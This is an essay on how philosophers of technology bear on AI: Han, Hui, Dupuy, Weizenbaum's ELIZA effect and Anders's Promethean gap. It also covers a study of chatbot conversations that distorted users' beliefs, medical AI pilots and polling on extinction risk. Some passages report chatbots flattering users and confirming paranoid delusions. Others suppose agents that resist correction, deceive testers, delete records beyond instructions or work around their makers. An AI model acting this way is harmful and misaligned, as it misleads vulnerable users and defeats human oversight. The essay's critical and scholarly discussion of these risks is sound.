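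Han also says AI only chooses among options that somebody supplied in advance. By this standard AlphaGo Zero doesn't think, since the rules of Go had already determined which moves were possible. But the same rules limit human players, so a Go master doesn't think either. Han seems to reserve "thinking" for rare events such as the start of a new philosophy, in which case most people seldom think.

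Han offers little argument for readers who disagree. In ArtReview's *Byung-Chul Han*, he compares his method to a haiku. He writes "It-is-so" and expects the reader to see it.

Han's revision of Heidegger's early work is more useful. In *Being and Time*, people find their way around the world by handling things such as hammers. Han points out that we now live among devices that watch and respond to us. A smart home that orders the food and sets the heating relieves its resident of every care, and for Heidegger care is what makes a life human. An AI agent that runs someone's diary, answers her friends and chooses her presents takes this much further, whether or not the agent thinks.

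### Hui, feedback and Chinese technology

Yuk Hui, who wrote his doctorate under Stiegler (Berggruen Institute, *Yuk Hui*), rejects much of this effort to separate people from machines. In *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines* (2023), he complains that philosophers still picture the computer as a kind of clock, which stops if one gear fails. A machine with feedback can correct itself, and a learning machine can also improve its model by dealing with noise and failure. Hui calls such machines recursive. Heidegger's power plant on the Rhine, which took in water and sent out current, is a poor model for them. Jonas drew a firm line between feedback and life. Hui thinks feedback makes machines behave more like organisms, though he doesn't expect them to become human.

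Hui uses this idea against the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following English instructions. People outside believe he understands Chinese, but he doesn't, and Searle concluded that a computer running a program doesn't either. Hui objects that today's machines don't work in such a linear way. But the instructions could tell the man to keep notes on his earlier answers and use them to revise his rules. He would then be carrying out a recursive program and still know no Chinese. He can do this because, as Hui himself mentions, recursive functions are equivalent to Turing's step-by-step machine.

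Hui also departs from Heidegger on culture. In *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016), he argues that Heidegger's history of technology is a European one, and that other cultures have connected tools with the moral and cosmic order in their own ways, which he calls cosmotechnics. Chinese medicine, for instance, uses the same ideas of yin and yang that Chinese thinkers used to describe the cosmos. In *The Call of the Unknown in Art and Cosmotechnics* (Schwabsky and Hui, 2023), Hui describes even translating the word "technology" as a problem. In *Yuk Hui* (2024), he wants a diversity of technological thinking to resist the sameness that capitalism produces.

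AI is a hard case for him, because Chinese and American laboratories build very similar language models. He could answer that this is the sameness he objects to, but he would then need to describe an AI system that came from a different tradition.

### Dupuy and the warning that makes itself false

Hui also complains that the technology industry keeps announcing that people will be replaced and then works to replace them, a self-fulfilling prophecy. Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher who teaches at Stanford, has worked for more than twenty years on the opposite problem, the self-defeating prophecy. He took the problem from Jonas and looked for a solution in a parable by Anders.

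If a prophet warns of a disaster and people act in time to prevent it, her prophecy proves false and she looks like a fool. Ordinary warnings avoid this difficulty because they are conditional. The French traffic service Bison Futé forecasts jams so that drivers will travel at other times, but it only announces what would happen if nobody changed plans, so its forecast can be right even if the road stays clear.

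Dupuy argues in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* that warnings are too weak to prevent great catastrophes, because people can know that something is coming without believing it. They had known about global warming for more than a quarter of a century, he wrote, and had done very little. So he wants the prophet to announce the future that will actually happen, which means allowing for how people will react to the announcement. The prophecy comes true only if that reaction produces the future she announced. Dupuy calls such a future a fixed point, a term he borrows from mathematics.

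| Announcement | Reaction | Result | Does it come true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All will be well | People relax | Catastrophe | No |
| Catastrophe is coming, and people believe they can prevent it | They act | No catastrophe | No |
| Catastrophe is coming whatever anyone does | They give up | Catastrophe | Yes |
| People will escape, but only just | They stay on guard | A narrow escape | Yes |

Dupuy attributes the announcement that nobody can do anything to the French "collapsologists", who predict the end of industrial civilisation. A forecast that rivals will build a dangerous AI model can be a harmful fixed point of the same kind, coming true because people act on it. Every laboratory that believes the forecast speeds up, and its rivals then do too.

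Dupuy (2020), in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, takes the near misses of the Cold War as a model. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, attributed the world's survival to luck. Dupuy suggests that repeated frights may also have protected people from complacency. He wants a future in which the catastrophe keeps as small a weight as possible, enough to frighten people without taking away their hope.

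Dupuy distinguishes certainty, which concerns what people know, from necessity, which concerns whether things could turn out otherwise. People often summarise his view as the advice to treat the catastrophe as certain in order to avert it, which he calls absurd because it confuses the two. On his account, people can agree to plan around a fixed future while knowing that it depends on what they do, as the French did with their five-year plans. The confusion is understandable, since *Making Catastrophe 'Possible'*, a 2025 review of one of his books, quotes him as calling catastrophes "ineluctable".

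He may not need this machinery. "You will only just escape, and only if you stay on guard" is an ordinary conditional warning with a frightening tone, and it raises no paradox. The harder problem is to tell a successful warning from a false alarm afterwards. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that might misread the date, and very little went wrong. But little went wrong in Italy either, which had prepared much less, so the danger was probably smaller than many had feared. A catastrophe that would affect everyone allows no such comparison between countries. If laboratories delay a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, and no attack follows, supporters and opponents of the delay will both say that events proved them right.

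### Their replies to AI safety

Most of these philosophers either dismiss AI safety or say little about it. Hui calls the singularity, the supposed moment when machines escape human control, a harmful myth, and traces the fear of it to biblical ideas about the end of time. He wants people to suspend their stereotypes about machines rather than suspend AI development. But the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. He also observes that few people now fear losing control of cars or aeroplanes, but his own theory suggests why AI might be different. A machine that learns to deal with unexpected obstacles may also learn to deal with people who try to correct it.

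Yuk Hui has since turned to alignment. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui* (2026), he considers it the wrong question because norms differ between and within countries, and because a machine only follows rules that somebody else imposed. These differences make it hard to decide whose norms an AI system should follow. But hardly anyone wants an agent to delete a company's records when told to tidy them, and developers still can't rule that out, because the agent may not follow the rules they tried to impose.

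In a 2024 essay, *The Danger of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor argued that calling AI "superhuman" reduces people to the economically useful tasks they perform. That is a fair objection to the word, but it has no bearing on whether people could stop such a system. Azaïs, in *Artificial Intelligence, or the End of Technics*, extends Ellul to AI and reads the singularity as an allegory of people's present dependence on technology. He describes the singularity as the moment when AI attains a form of consciousness, but I. J. Good's original argument about machines that design better machines requires only that they be good at design.

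Stiegler discussed Bostrom's book on superintelligence by way of an article by the American writer Kevin Kelly, who objected that intelligence has many dimensions and that no single scale runs from a mouse to a genius. Kelly is right that squirrels can remember where they buried thousands of acorns, but a system could be dangerous if it were better than people at a few things, such as persuasion and breaking into computers, without ranking above them on any general scale. Coeckelbergh, in *AI Ethics* (2020), sets out Bostrom's case at some length before concluding that such fears distract people from present problems. Han's chapter on AI ignores superintelligence, and he sees the greatest danger in people starting to think like machines. Feenberg wrote his main books before superintelligence became a public issue.

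Dupuy is the exception. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2004), he and the physicist Alexei Grinbaum recalled a conjecture by the mathematician John von Neumann about machines that build other machines. Below a threshold of complexity, each machine would make something simpler than itself, and above it complexity could grow. Von Neumann thought that beyond this point it would be easier to build a machine than to describe everything it does, and that its builder would be as helpless before it as people are before complex natural phenomena. His point about description fits language models well, since engineers can explain in a few pages how they train a model they don't fully understand.

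## 2022 to 2026: the ELIZA effect and the judgements given to language models

In *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966), the article that introduced his chatbot, Weizenbaum wrote that once people learn how a program works, "its magic crumbles away" and they think they could have written it themselves. ELIZA was simple enough to explain this way, since it only matched keywords and filled in templates. But since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, hundreds of millions of people have started talking to programs that even their developers can't fully explain.

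### Where the phrase comes from

Weizenbaum described the ELIZA effect, but the phrase itself seems to be later. It doesn't appear in his 1967 article about ELIZA, and the passage that writers usually quote from his 1976 book uses the words "powerful delusional thinking" instead. Many articles nevertheless credit him with the phrase, including IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, which reports that he gave the effect this name. *The Limits of Computation* dates the 1976 passage to 1967, nine years too early. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* is more careful and says the effect is now known by that name.

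The phrase "ELIZA effect" does not appear in an early version of *The Jargon File*, a glossary of programmers' slang that circulated at MIT and Stanford, or in the version of November 1990. People were using it in online forums by 1991. Programmers may have said it for years before anyone wrote it down, so its absence from the glossary shows only that it was not yet standard.

When the glossary did get an entry for *ELIZA effect*, the term had a broader meaning than it does today: people's tendency to attach associations from past experience to a term. The example was the plus sign, which has no inherent connection to addition but can stand for it in a programming language because people already associate the two. The editors thought the effect useful there, but warned that it "can blind you to serious shortcomings" in an AI system. The warning was for people who analyse such systems, who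 can presumably fool themselves too.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave the phrase "ELIZA effect" its current meaning in 1995, when he described people reading "far more understanding than is warranted" into words that a computer has strung together. Critics of the AI industry now commonly use the phrase. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists it as a keyword beside "technology hype".

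Hofstadter defined the ELIZA effect as reading more understanding into a program's output "than is warranted", so a critic who accuses someone of it has to know how much the program understands. ELIZA understood nothing, so the accusation was always fair. It is harder to justify with current models because people disagree about how much they understand.

### What Weizenbaum reported

In his 1966 article on ELIZA, Weizenbaum reported that some people were very hard to convince that the program wasn't human. He thought that a program that seems to understand might also seem to have judgement that people should trust, and he warned that "a certain danger lurks there."

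Weizenbaum's best-known evidence is a story about his secretary. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967), she has watched him work on ELIZA for a long time and one day asks to try it. After typing a few sentences, she asks him to leave the room. He told the story there to show how well the program kept up its illusion, and added that of course she knew she was talking to a machine. In 1976 he used it to show how quickly people became emotionally involved with computers. In a later interview, broadcast by the podcast 99% Invisible, he said instead that he had invited her to try the program and was looking over her shoulder while she typed.

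For *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), Berry and Ciston searched MIT's records for the secretary. They found that later writers often confuse her with the "young lady" in Weizenbaum's published sample conversation. In a March 1965 version of that conversation, the young woman hopes to get along with her father, but in the published version it is her mother. Berry and Ciston wondered whether either woman was a composite of several users, or even a running joke at MIT, although they accept that a secretary did use ELIZA. In August 2024 they added that they were almost certain of the secretary's name and were debating how to acknowledge her. She therefore probably existed, but the story of what she did comes only from Weizenbaum.

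The story of Weizenbaum's secretary asking him to leave the room while she used ELIZA proves less than people usually claim. Anyone might want her boss to leave while she typed something personal, even if she thought of the program as a kind of diary. The evidence from Weizenbaum's other users is also hard to interpret, because he told them to imagine a problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist and never drop the role. Some of what looked like belief may have been people following his instructions.

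Weizenbaum's opinion of his programs changed more than his later reputation suggests. In 1967 he argued that nobody ever completely understands anybody else, because that would mean sharing the other person's whole life. He thought the useful question was whether a machine understood well enough for a particular purpose, and he claimed that some scripts for a newer version of ELIZA did. When a user asked one of them, a geometry script, for the area of a ball, it asked whether to treat the ball as a circle and, after the user said no, as a sphere. Weizenbaum designed this script to reveal its misunderstandings because he disliked how the therapist script hid them to keep the conversation going. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) complain that most accounts leave out such work and describe only the simple therapist.

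### Evidence from current chatbots

Surveys show that many people will at least consider that a language model has feelings. For *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024), Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming questioned 300 US residents about ChatGPT. A majority thought there was some possibility that it had experiences, and frequent users rated the possibility higher. The survey doesn't establish whether using a chatbot produces this belief or people who already hold it use chatbots more. Plenty of philosophers would also give the cautious answer that there is some possibility.

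A survey also doesn't show what people do with their beliefs. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from one week in December 2025 to find out how often a conversation could lead people to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They called this situational disempowerment. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

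A small model first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each of three risks: that the conversation distorted the user's picture of reality, that the user handed over moral judgements to the chatbot, and that the user handed over personal decisions or actions to it. It also rated four conditions that might make the risks worse, including emotional attachment to the chatbot and treating it as an authority. To protect privacy, the team studied patterns using model-written summaries of groups of similar conversations.

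| What the model looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe risk of distorting the user's picture of reality | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had in fact adopted a distorted picture | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had in fact acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
| A severely vulnerable user, for example in an acute crisis | about 1 in 300 |
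| Moderate or severe risk of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, in conversations about health | about 5% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | under 1% |

In some of the worst conversations, users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them. The chatbot treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof and replied with words like "CONFIRMED". In others, users had the chatbot write all their romantic messages, and it also gave them instructions, such as to wait three or four hours before sending one. Some later regretted it and told the chatbot that "it wasn't me".

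These results go beyond what ELIZA could do, since it could turn a frightened man's sentence into a question but couldn't give him evidence for his fears. Sharma and colleagues found that chatbots most often distorted users' beliefs by agreeing enthusiastically with what they already thought, and less often by inventing facts. Weizenbaum's phrase "delusional thinking" was an exaggeration for a secretary who wanted privacy, but it literally describes some of these users.

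The rates are uncertain, partly because the worst cases are so rare. A rate of 0.076% means about 1,140 conversations out of 1.5 million. If the model had wrongly labelled just one in 2,000 harmless conversations "severe", about 750 of those 1,140 would be mistakes. In the team's comparison, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of people's, but the scale has only four levels, and a "moderate" conversation rated "severe" would still be within one level. Other errors would make the rates too low. The first stage discarded roughly a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, and people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it so. The team counted conversations, not people, so the study doesn't show what share of users were affected.

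The rate is tiny, but the team estimates that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs.

Users also gave a thumbs-up to risky conversations more often than to the average conversation in the feedback data. Developers have long trained models partly on such ratings, so they may have been rewarding the flattery. The share of risky conversations in user feedback appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but the team couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people who send feedback had changed.

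As a remedy, Sharma and colleagues suggest that chatbots should help people find out what they themselves value. They cite Carl Rogers, the therapist whose style Weizenbaum parodied with ELIZA in 1966.

Courts may soon have to consider cases of this kind. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Tech Policy Press, October 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading" protections for different ages. The states would have to prove in each case that the chatbot caused the harm.

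### Relying on a program that is usually right

People who thought ELIZA understood them were wrong and had nothing to gain from relying on it, whereas a user of a current model may be right to rely on it and still be wrong about what it is.

Suppose a widow asks a chatbot about the rules for her pension. She checks its first few answers with the pension office, and they are correct, so she has good reason to trust it about pensions. Then she asks whether her late husband's brother is cheating her over the house. The chatbot has only her side of the story, but its answer is just as confident and well organised, and nothing in the conversation shows that it is much less reliable. Sharma and colleagues found that distortions were most often about what other people think or intend.

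Weizenbaum's 1967 article helps explain why such a mistake can now last so long. He observed that people make excuses for a conversational partner until the excuses become too many, and then "the entire image may crumble". ELIZA's replies got worse as soon as someone stopped playing the patient, so users who tested it quickly found out what it was. Current models seldom fail in this way. The widow may believe for years that the chatbot worries about her between conversations, or would contact her if it realised it had made a mistake, without getting a reply that makes her doubt this.

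She can correct these beliefs without first deciding whether the model understands anything. An ordinary chatbot doesn't think about her when she isn't using it. It won't contact her to correct last week's advice, and it isn't harmed if she loses the house. Its maker may replace it overnight with a version that behaves differently. A company could tell its customers all of these facts about its product.

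Another such belief is that the conversation is private. ELIZA printed its conversations on paper, so the secretary could have torn off the sheet and taken it home. The companies that run chatbots usually store what people type, and Sharma and colleagues could do their study only because Anthropic had the conversations.

The popular remedy of telling people that they are talking to a machine does stop outright deception, but it does little about people who already know this and still assume that the machine has a friend's loyalty or an adviser's duty to them. Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a machine, and so do nearly all the people who confide in chatbots now.

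### Accuracy, accountability and respect in medicine

In 1976 Weizenbaum accepted that computers might reach correct decisions in court or in psychiatry, but argued that they ought not to make them. People can now test what would be lost by applying that principle to medicine, where AI has become very accurate.

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports a study that the company published in *Science*. Microsoft's system and a group of general physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while the physicians, who had reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

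Simulated cases leave out some of a doctor's difficulties, such as a patient who lies about how much he drinks. Generalists would also normally send the hardest cases to a specialist. But among a hundred patients with ordinary emergencies, 33 more would get the right diagnosis from the system than from a doctor. The study doesn't refute Weizenbaum, who had already granted that machines might be correct, but it does mean that a patient who followed his principle and insisted on a human diagnosis would be taking a serious risk.

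Diagnosis may not be the sort of decision Weizenbaum had in mind. A scan can often settle whether a patient has a blood clot, whoever suggested it, but it can't settle what sentence a thief deserves or whether a dying woman should spend her last months in hospital. His rule that a computer may decide but shouldn't choose allows a machine to look for the clot. The rule is less clear when the treatment is dangerous, because the accurate answer then becomes part of a choice the patient has to make.

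A small pilot in Utah shows how people are trying to arrange accountability for an AI's decisions. On 5 October 2026 the state began letting an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), the AI may choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

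Weizenbaum feared that nobody would be responsible once computers made decisions. Utah shows that this needn't happen, because a state can name the people who must check the program and can hold a company to the state's conditions. But people check fewer of the prescriptions as the program goes on. If the program harms the 50th patient, she can ask the physician who approved her prescription to explain it, whereas the 5,000th patient may find that no person looked at hers.

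If the program makes a harmful choice for one patient in 200 and the physician always notices, the chance that 500 reviews find no harmful choice is 0.995^500, about 8%, so they would very probably reveal the problem. If the program harms only one patient in 5,000, the chance that they find nothing is 0.9998^500, about 90%, so mistakes this rare would probably get past this stage. That is tolerable for acne cream, where the short list of treatments limits the damage. The reviews would be a weak safeguard for stronger drugs, and Utah already lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions.

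Better accuracy affects Weizenbaum's argument about respect less than the rest of his case. He objected to machine therapists partly because their sympathy was a pretence. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, once his friend, replied in effect that sympathy depended on what the patient heard. If a patient told Colby she was depressed, he would sympathise, and so would his program.

Colby wanted such a program because he had worked in a poorly funded state hospital where patients might see a therapist once a month, as 99% Invisible recounts. Weizenbaum compared the machine with a good human therapist, while Colby compared it with no therapist at all. Colby's comparison is still the realistic one for many people. But it can also become a reason never to hire anyone, since a hospital that uses such a program will find it easier to leave posts empty. Some people also find it easier to confess to a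 machine because it won't think less of them, and they may get something from it that a doctor can't offer.

Human doctors can also fail to respect patients. Sharma and colleagues point out that doctors control what patients learn about their own bodies and which drugs they can have, and that medicine responded with ethical training and rules that protect patients' right to decide. Developers could write similar rules for a medical AI and check that it explains the options and leaves the decision to the patient. But better software won't meet a patient's wish for the company of someone who knows that he will also die.

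### Books that simulate the critics

In 2026, machine-written books appeared that simulate Ellul, Jonas and other critics of technology. Ellul and Jonas died in the 1990s, so neither wrote about language models. A model can imitate them fairly well because it has learned from their books and from what others wrote about them.

The ELIZA effect is especially strong when a language model imitates a real thinker. ELIZA's users had to imagine somebody behind the words, but a reader of a simulated Ellul knows that Ellul existed and thought hard about technology, and can easily transfer his authority to sentences he never wrote. The imitation may contain good arguments, which the reader can judge on their merits, but it is not evidence of what Ellul thought. It is also likely to be wrong on the very questions that make people want to consult him. For example, Ellul dismissed stories about murderous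 computers, but a model asked for his opinion of AI could easily have him predict them, because so much writing about AI does.

Someone who disagrees with the simulated Jonas has no author to argue with. Weizenbaum made the same complaint about the Pentagon's programs. Scholars also make mistakes about these writers, but other people can trace the mistakes. Anyone who doubts the date that *The Limits of Computation* gives for Weizenbaum's remark about delusional thinking can find the remark on page 7 of his 1976 book. Nobody can look up a sentence that a model made up for Jonas, because he never wrote it.

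## 1956 to 2026: Anders, nuclear weapons and the debate on AI extinction

The University of Minnesota Press published the English translation of the first volume of Anders's main book, *The Obsolescence of the Human*, on 23 December 2025, nearly seventy years after the German edition. Reviewers soon applied it to AI, although its last chapter, the closest to the debate on extinction, is about the hydrogen bomb. In May 2023, AI scientists and company leaders had already signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

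### The Promethean gap and Promethean shame

Anders thought that people could once imagine far more than they could do. A king might imagine wiping out a rival nation, but his soldiers would have had to kill its people one at a time. Modern technology reversed this. In *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957), Anders wrote that a person can at best repent one murder and perhaps imagine ten, but that "to destroy a hundred thousand people causes no difficulties whatsoever".

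Anders called this the Promethean gap, after the Titan who gave people fire. Dawsey lists four forms it takes in the book: people can make more than they can imagine, they can do more than they can feel, their knowledge outruns their conscience, and their bodies are a poor fit for their machines. Anders believed that the gap removes an ordinary restraint on violence. Most people hesitate to hit somebody partly because they can picture the pain, but nobody can picture a hundred thousand deaths.

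Anders's favourite example was Claude Eatherly, the American pilot who flew a weather plane over Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and signalled that conditions were good enough for the bomber. Robert Bellafiore, who retold the story in Compact in September 2026, points out that Eatherly's tasks that day hardly differed from those of his earlier flights. Eatherly later tried several times to kill himself and spent time in psychiatric hospitals. Anders wrote to him for years and asked in one letter, "How should one repent 200,000?" The journalist William Bradford Huie disputed in 1964 whether guilt over Hiroshima had caused Eatherly's troubles, so Eatherly is a better example of how little a person may have to do to take part in a massacre than of remorse.

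Promethean shame, a different idea, is Anders's name for people's shame at having been born instead of manufactured. According to Anna Pollmann's *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders*, the book starts with a 1942 diary entry about a visit to a technology museum in California. When one of the complicated machines started up, Anders's companion lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back, as if they were clumsy, outdated tools.

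One man's posture is weak evidence that people in general feel ashamed before machines. People still enjoy chess even though a phone can beat them, and few runners are ashamed of being slower than a car. The idea applies better to jobs where employers compare people with machines, and Anders drew on his own factory work in exile. A translator whose manager shows her the software's output beside her own may well feel the same shame as the man in the museum.

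Bellafiore uses Promethean shame to explain why some people want to merge with AI. He argues that they can't bear being inferior to a machine, so they build better machines in the hope of becoming one. The explanation is ingenious, but he offers no evidence about anyone's motives, and people who hope to live longer have an obvious reason to merge that doesn't involve shame.

### Why the bomb is not a means

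Anders defined a means as something that disappears into its end, as a path does when the walker arrives. But an all-out nuclear war would destroy whatever its planners wanted to achieve, along with the planners. Anders concluded that the bomb is not a means, and that governments should not produce it like a refrigerator or toothpaste, "about the manufacture of which no one consults us".

In the book he went further and claimed that even the bomb's smallest effect would exceed any political or military purpose. This holds for a war fought with thousands of hydrogen bombs but not for a single bomb, since the United States destroyed two cities in 1945 and went on pursuing its aims.

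Governments usually answer that they keep the bomb only to deter others. Anders replied that nobody had ever made a product solely in order not to use it, and that the Americans had used the bomb. Deterrence has probably helped prevent war between the nuclear powers, and to that extent the bomb has served as a means. But a threat works only if people are ready to carry it out, and carrying out this one would destroy everything it was meant to protect.

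He also thought that getting rid of the bombs would not end the danger, because people would still know how to make them. The only possible goal was therefore "never to use the thing, although we cannot help having it".

### Apocalypse blindness

Apocalypse blindness is the inability to take in a catastrophe that one knows is possible. Anders gave several reasons for it besides the limits of feeling. People who believe the world must keep getting better rule out its end without noticing. Under the division of labour, people also learn to see every problem as belonging to some department. At first they think they are not allowed to interfere with the politicians and generals who deal with the bomb, and eventually they think they don't need to.

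Anders said that the 1950s were an age of inability to fear, and he called the journalists' phrase "age of fear" a cliché. He wanted people to practise being afraid, and to stretch their imagination and feelings until both matched what they were able to do. He called this widening one's "moral fantasy".

A reviewer in Public Discourse (March 2026) admires Anders's diagnosis but finds his remedy too vague, objecting that he wanted people to reshape their imagination but couldn't describe the correct result. The reviewer recommends a Christian account of human nature instead. The objection to vagueness is fair even for readers who don't want that account. Fear can help an engineer grasp how terrible a mistake would be, but she can't use it to work out which of two AI models is the dangerous one.

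### Anders in English

Before 2025, English readers had little more than fragments. In 1956 the American magazine Dissent printed a short excerpt from the chapter on the bomb under the title *Reflections on the H Bomb*. Ernst Schraube, a psychologist at Roskilde University in Denmark, wrote that German-speaking students of technology could hardly avoid Anders, but that most of his writing was unavailable in English.

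The article that did most to connect Anders with AI is Elke Schwarz's *Günther Anders in Silicon Valley*, published in 2019 in a special issue of the journal *Thesis Eleven*. Schwarz, a political theorist, described an industry whose promoters and critics both spoke of AI as something nobody could master, either an "incredible miracle" or an "incredible horror". She used Anders to turn attention back to the people who make AI and their responsibilities, and argued that moral imagination will waste away unless people exercise it.

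Schwarz returned to the subject after the translation appeared, in an essay for Political Theology which stresses that Anders never excused people by blaming their machines. She cites his 1964 open letter to Klaus Eichmann, whose father Adolf had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. Anders told Klaus that they were all "sons of an Eichmann world", in which people do their part in a vast process and don't ask what it produces.

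The reviewers of 2026 agree on little except that Anders matters now. Dawsey, writing in a socialist magazine, worries that Anders has replaced the conflict between workers and owners with a failing that everybody shares. Political Theology Network's *Günther Anders as Prophet* defends his exaggerations as what prophets do. The entry on Anders in RealClearBooks' *The Best Books of 2025* rates his analysis above anything that people now write about AI. It also applies his word "cozification", which means making something alien seem familiar, to flattering chatbots. The word suits them, but it has no bearing on whether AI could kill everyone.

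### The 2023 statement and the nuclear analogy

The Center for AI Safety released the statement on 30 May 2023. It was a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed by the Center included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to open up discussion.

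Anders would have understood that difficulty, since he told his readers to raise the alarm even if people laughed at them. But he would probably have disliked the sentence, because he thought that putting the bomb into a class of objects makes it one item among others and so trivialises it. An official with a list of priorities needs such classes, though, to divide a budget among them.

AI development resembles the building of the bomb more closely in some ways than in others. Private companies build the strongest AI models and sell access to millions of customers, so far more people take part than in the 1940s, when a government built the bomb in secret with public money. Anders's point about the division of labour still applies well. An engineer who speeds up a training run by 5% is doing work as routine as Eatherly's weather check, and nobody can say how much responsibility she would bear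 for a later disaster. But Eatherly's superiors did not warn him that the work might kill everyone, whereas anyone who has joined one of these companies since 2023 could have read that its chief executive thought it might.

A president can order a nuclear launch in minutes, but AI has no comparable moment of decision, because many people decide separately to train a larger model, release it or connect it to a bank's computers. Anders called the politicians who gambled with the bomb "lords of the bomb", as Grelz recounts, and insisted that no group has special competence where the end of the world is at stake. His claim about competence is half right for AI. Judging whether a model could deceive its testers requires understanding the technology, but a Turing Award gives nobody a better right to decide how much risk everyone else should bear.

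Photographs of Hiroshima showed the world what the bomb does. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe on that scale, so people who fear one have to rely on arguments and on much smaller accidents. Anders thought that imagination lags behind production. He called people of the atomic age "inverted Utopians" (quoted in e-flux's *Nothing but the End to Come?*) because they could not picture what they were able to make. Imagination did not lag in this way with AI, since novelists and playwrights pictured machines destroying humanity long before anyone could build a machine that held a conversation. Anders could answer that people can enjoy a film about killer robots without feeling what extinction would mean.

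The largest difference between the bomb and AI is that the bomb doesn't do anything until somebody drops it. Anders wrote that devices have "maxims" and told people to own only things whose maxims they could adopt as their own, but he meant that a weapon's design fixes how its user treats other people, whatever the user intends. An AI agent can plan, and its maxims may differ from its maker's, so Anders's solution doesn't work for it. If every government resolved never to use its bombs, the bombs would stay in their silos, but a firm's resolution not to misuse an agent gives no protection against an agent that works around the firm.

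Anders's remark about indestructible blueprints, by contrast, fits AI better than it fits the bomb. Someone who steals a model's weights has the model and needs only computers to run it, whereas building a warhead from stolen plans still takes uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to get.

AI also does a great deal of good. A program that finds a tumour is a means in Anders's sense, because the patient cares about the tumour and forgets the program. So his argument against the bomb applies to any AI system that might kill everyone, but not to AI in general. If such a system did kill everyone, nobody would be left to enjoy the profits or scientific discoveries it was built for. But a company may not know in advance which of its systems could do this, and it can defend a new system by pointing to the tumours its previous one found.

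### Whether people are blind to the danger

Recent polls in the United States would refute apocalypse blindness if the term meant that people don't know about the danger. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey for Yahoo News. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* give later figures.

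| Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|
| AI will destroy humanity (Yahoo News and YouGov, October 2025) | 53% thought it somewhat or very likely |
| AI will become too advanced for people to control (same survey) | 63% thought it somewhat or very likely |
| AI as a possible threat to human survival (Quinnipiac, September 2026) | 73% were concerned |
| Independent safety standards for AI companies (same poll) | 86% were in favour |
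| AI ending humanity, among liberals (YouGov) | 42% were concerned in 2023, 61% in 2026 |
| The same, among conservatives (YouGov) | 45% were concerned in 2023, 44% in 2026 |

Anders could accept all these figures, because he was talking about what people feel and do, and someone can tell a pollster that humanity will probably perish without feeling afraid or acting differently. Headlines also exaggerate the emotion. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported a Politico poll. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), apparently about the same poll, said that about two-thirds of people saw a moderate risk, which is far from terror.

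The YouGov figures are harder to reconcile with Anders's view that nobody is immune to the gap, whatever their position in life. A limit built into human feeling should affect liberals and conservatives alike, yet concern rose by 19 points in one group and stayed level in the other. Politics evidently affects how people answer, though it may not affect how they feel.

Using AI every day is weak evidence about whether a person fears it, because one person who stops makes no noticeable difference to the risk. Some writers still find it telling that people who fear AI use it daily, and in the October 2025 survey, 85% of those who had tried chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. People's political opinions are a better guide to what they believe or feel. Quinnipiac found overwhelming support for safety standards, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want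 to slow AI development without stopping it.

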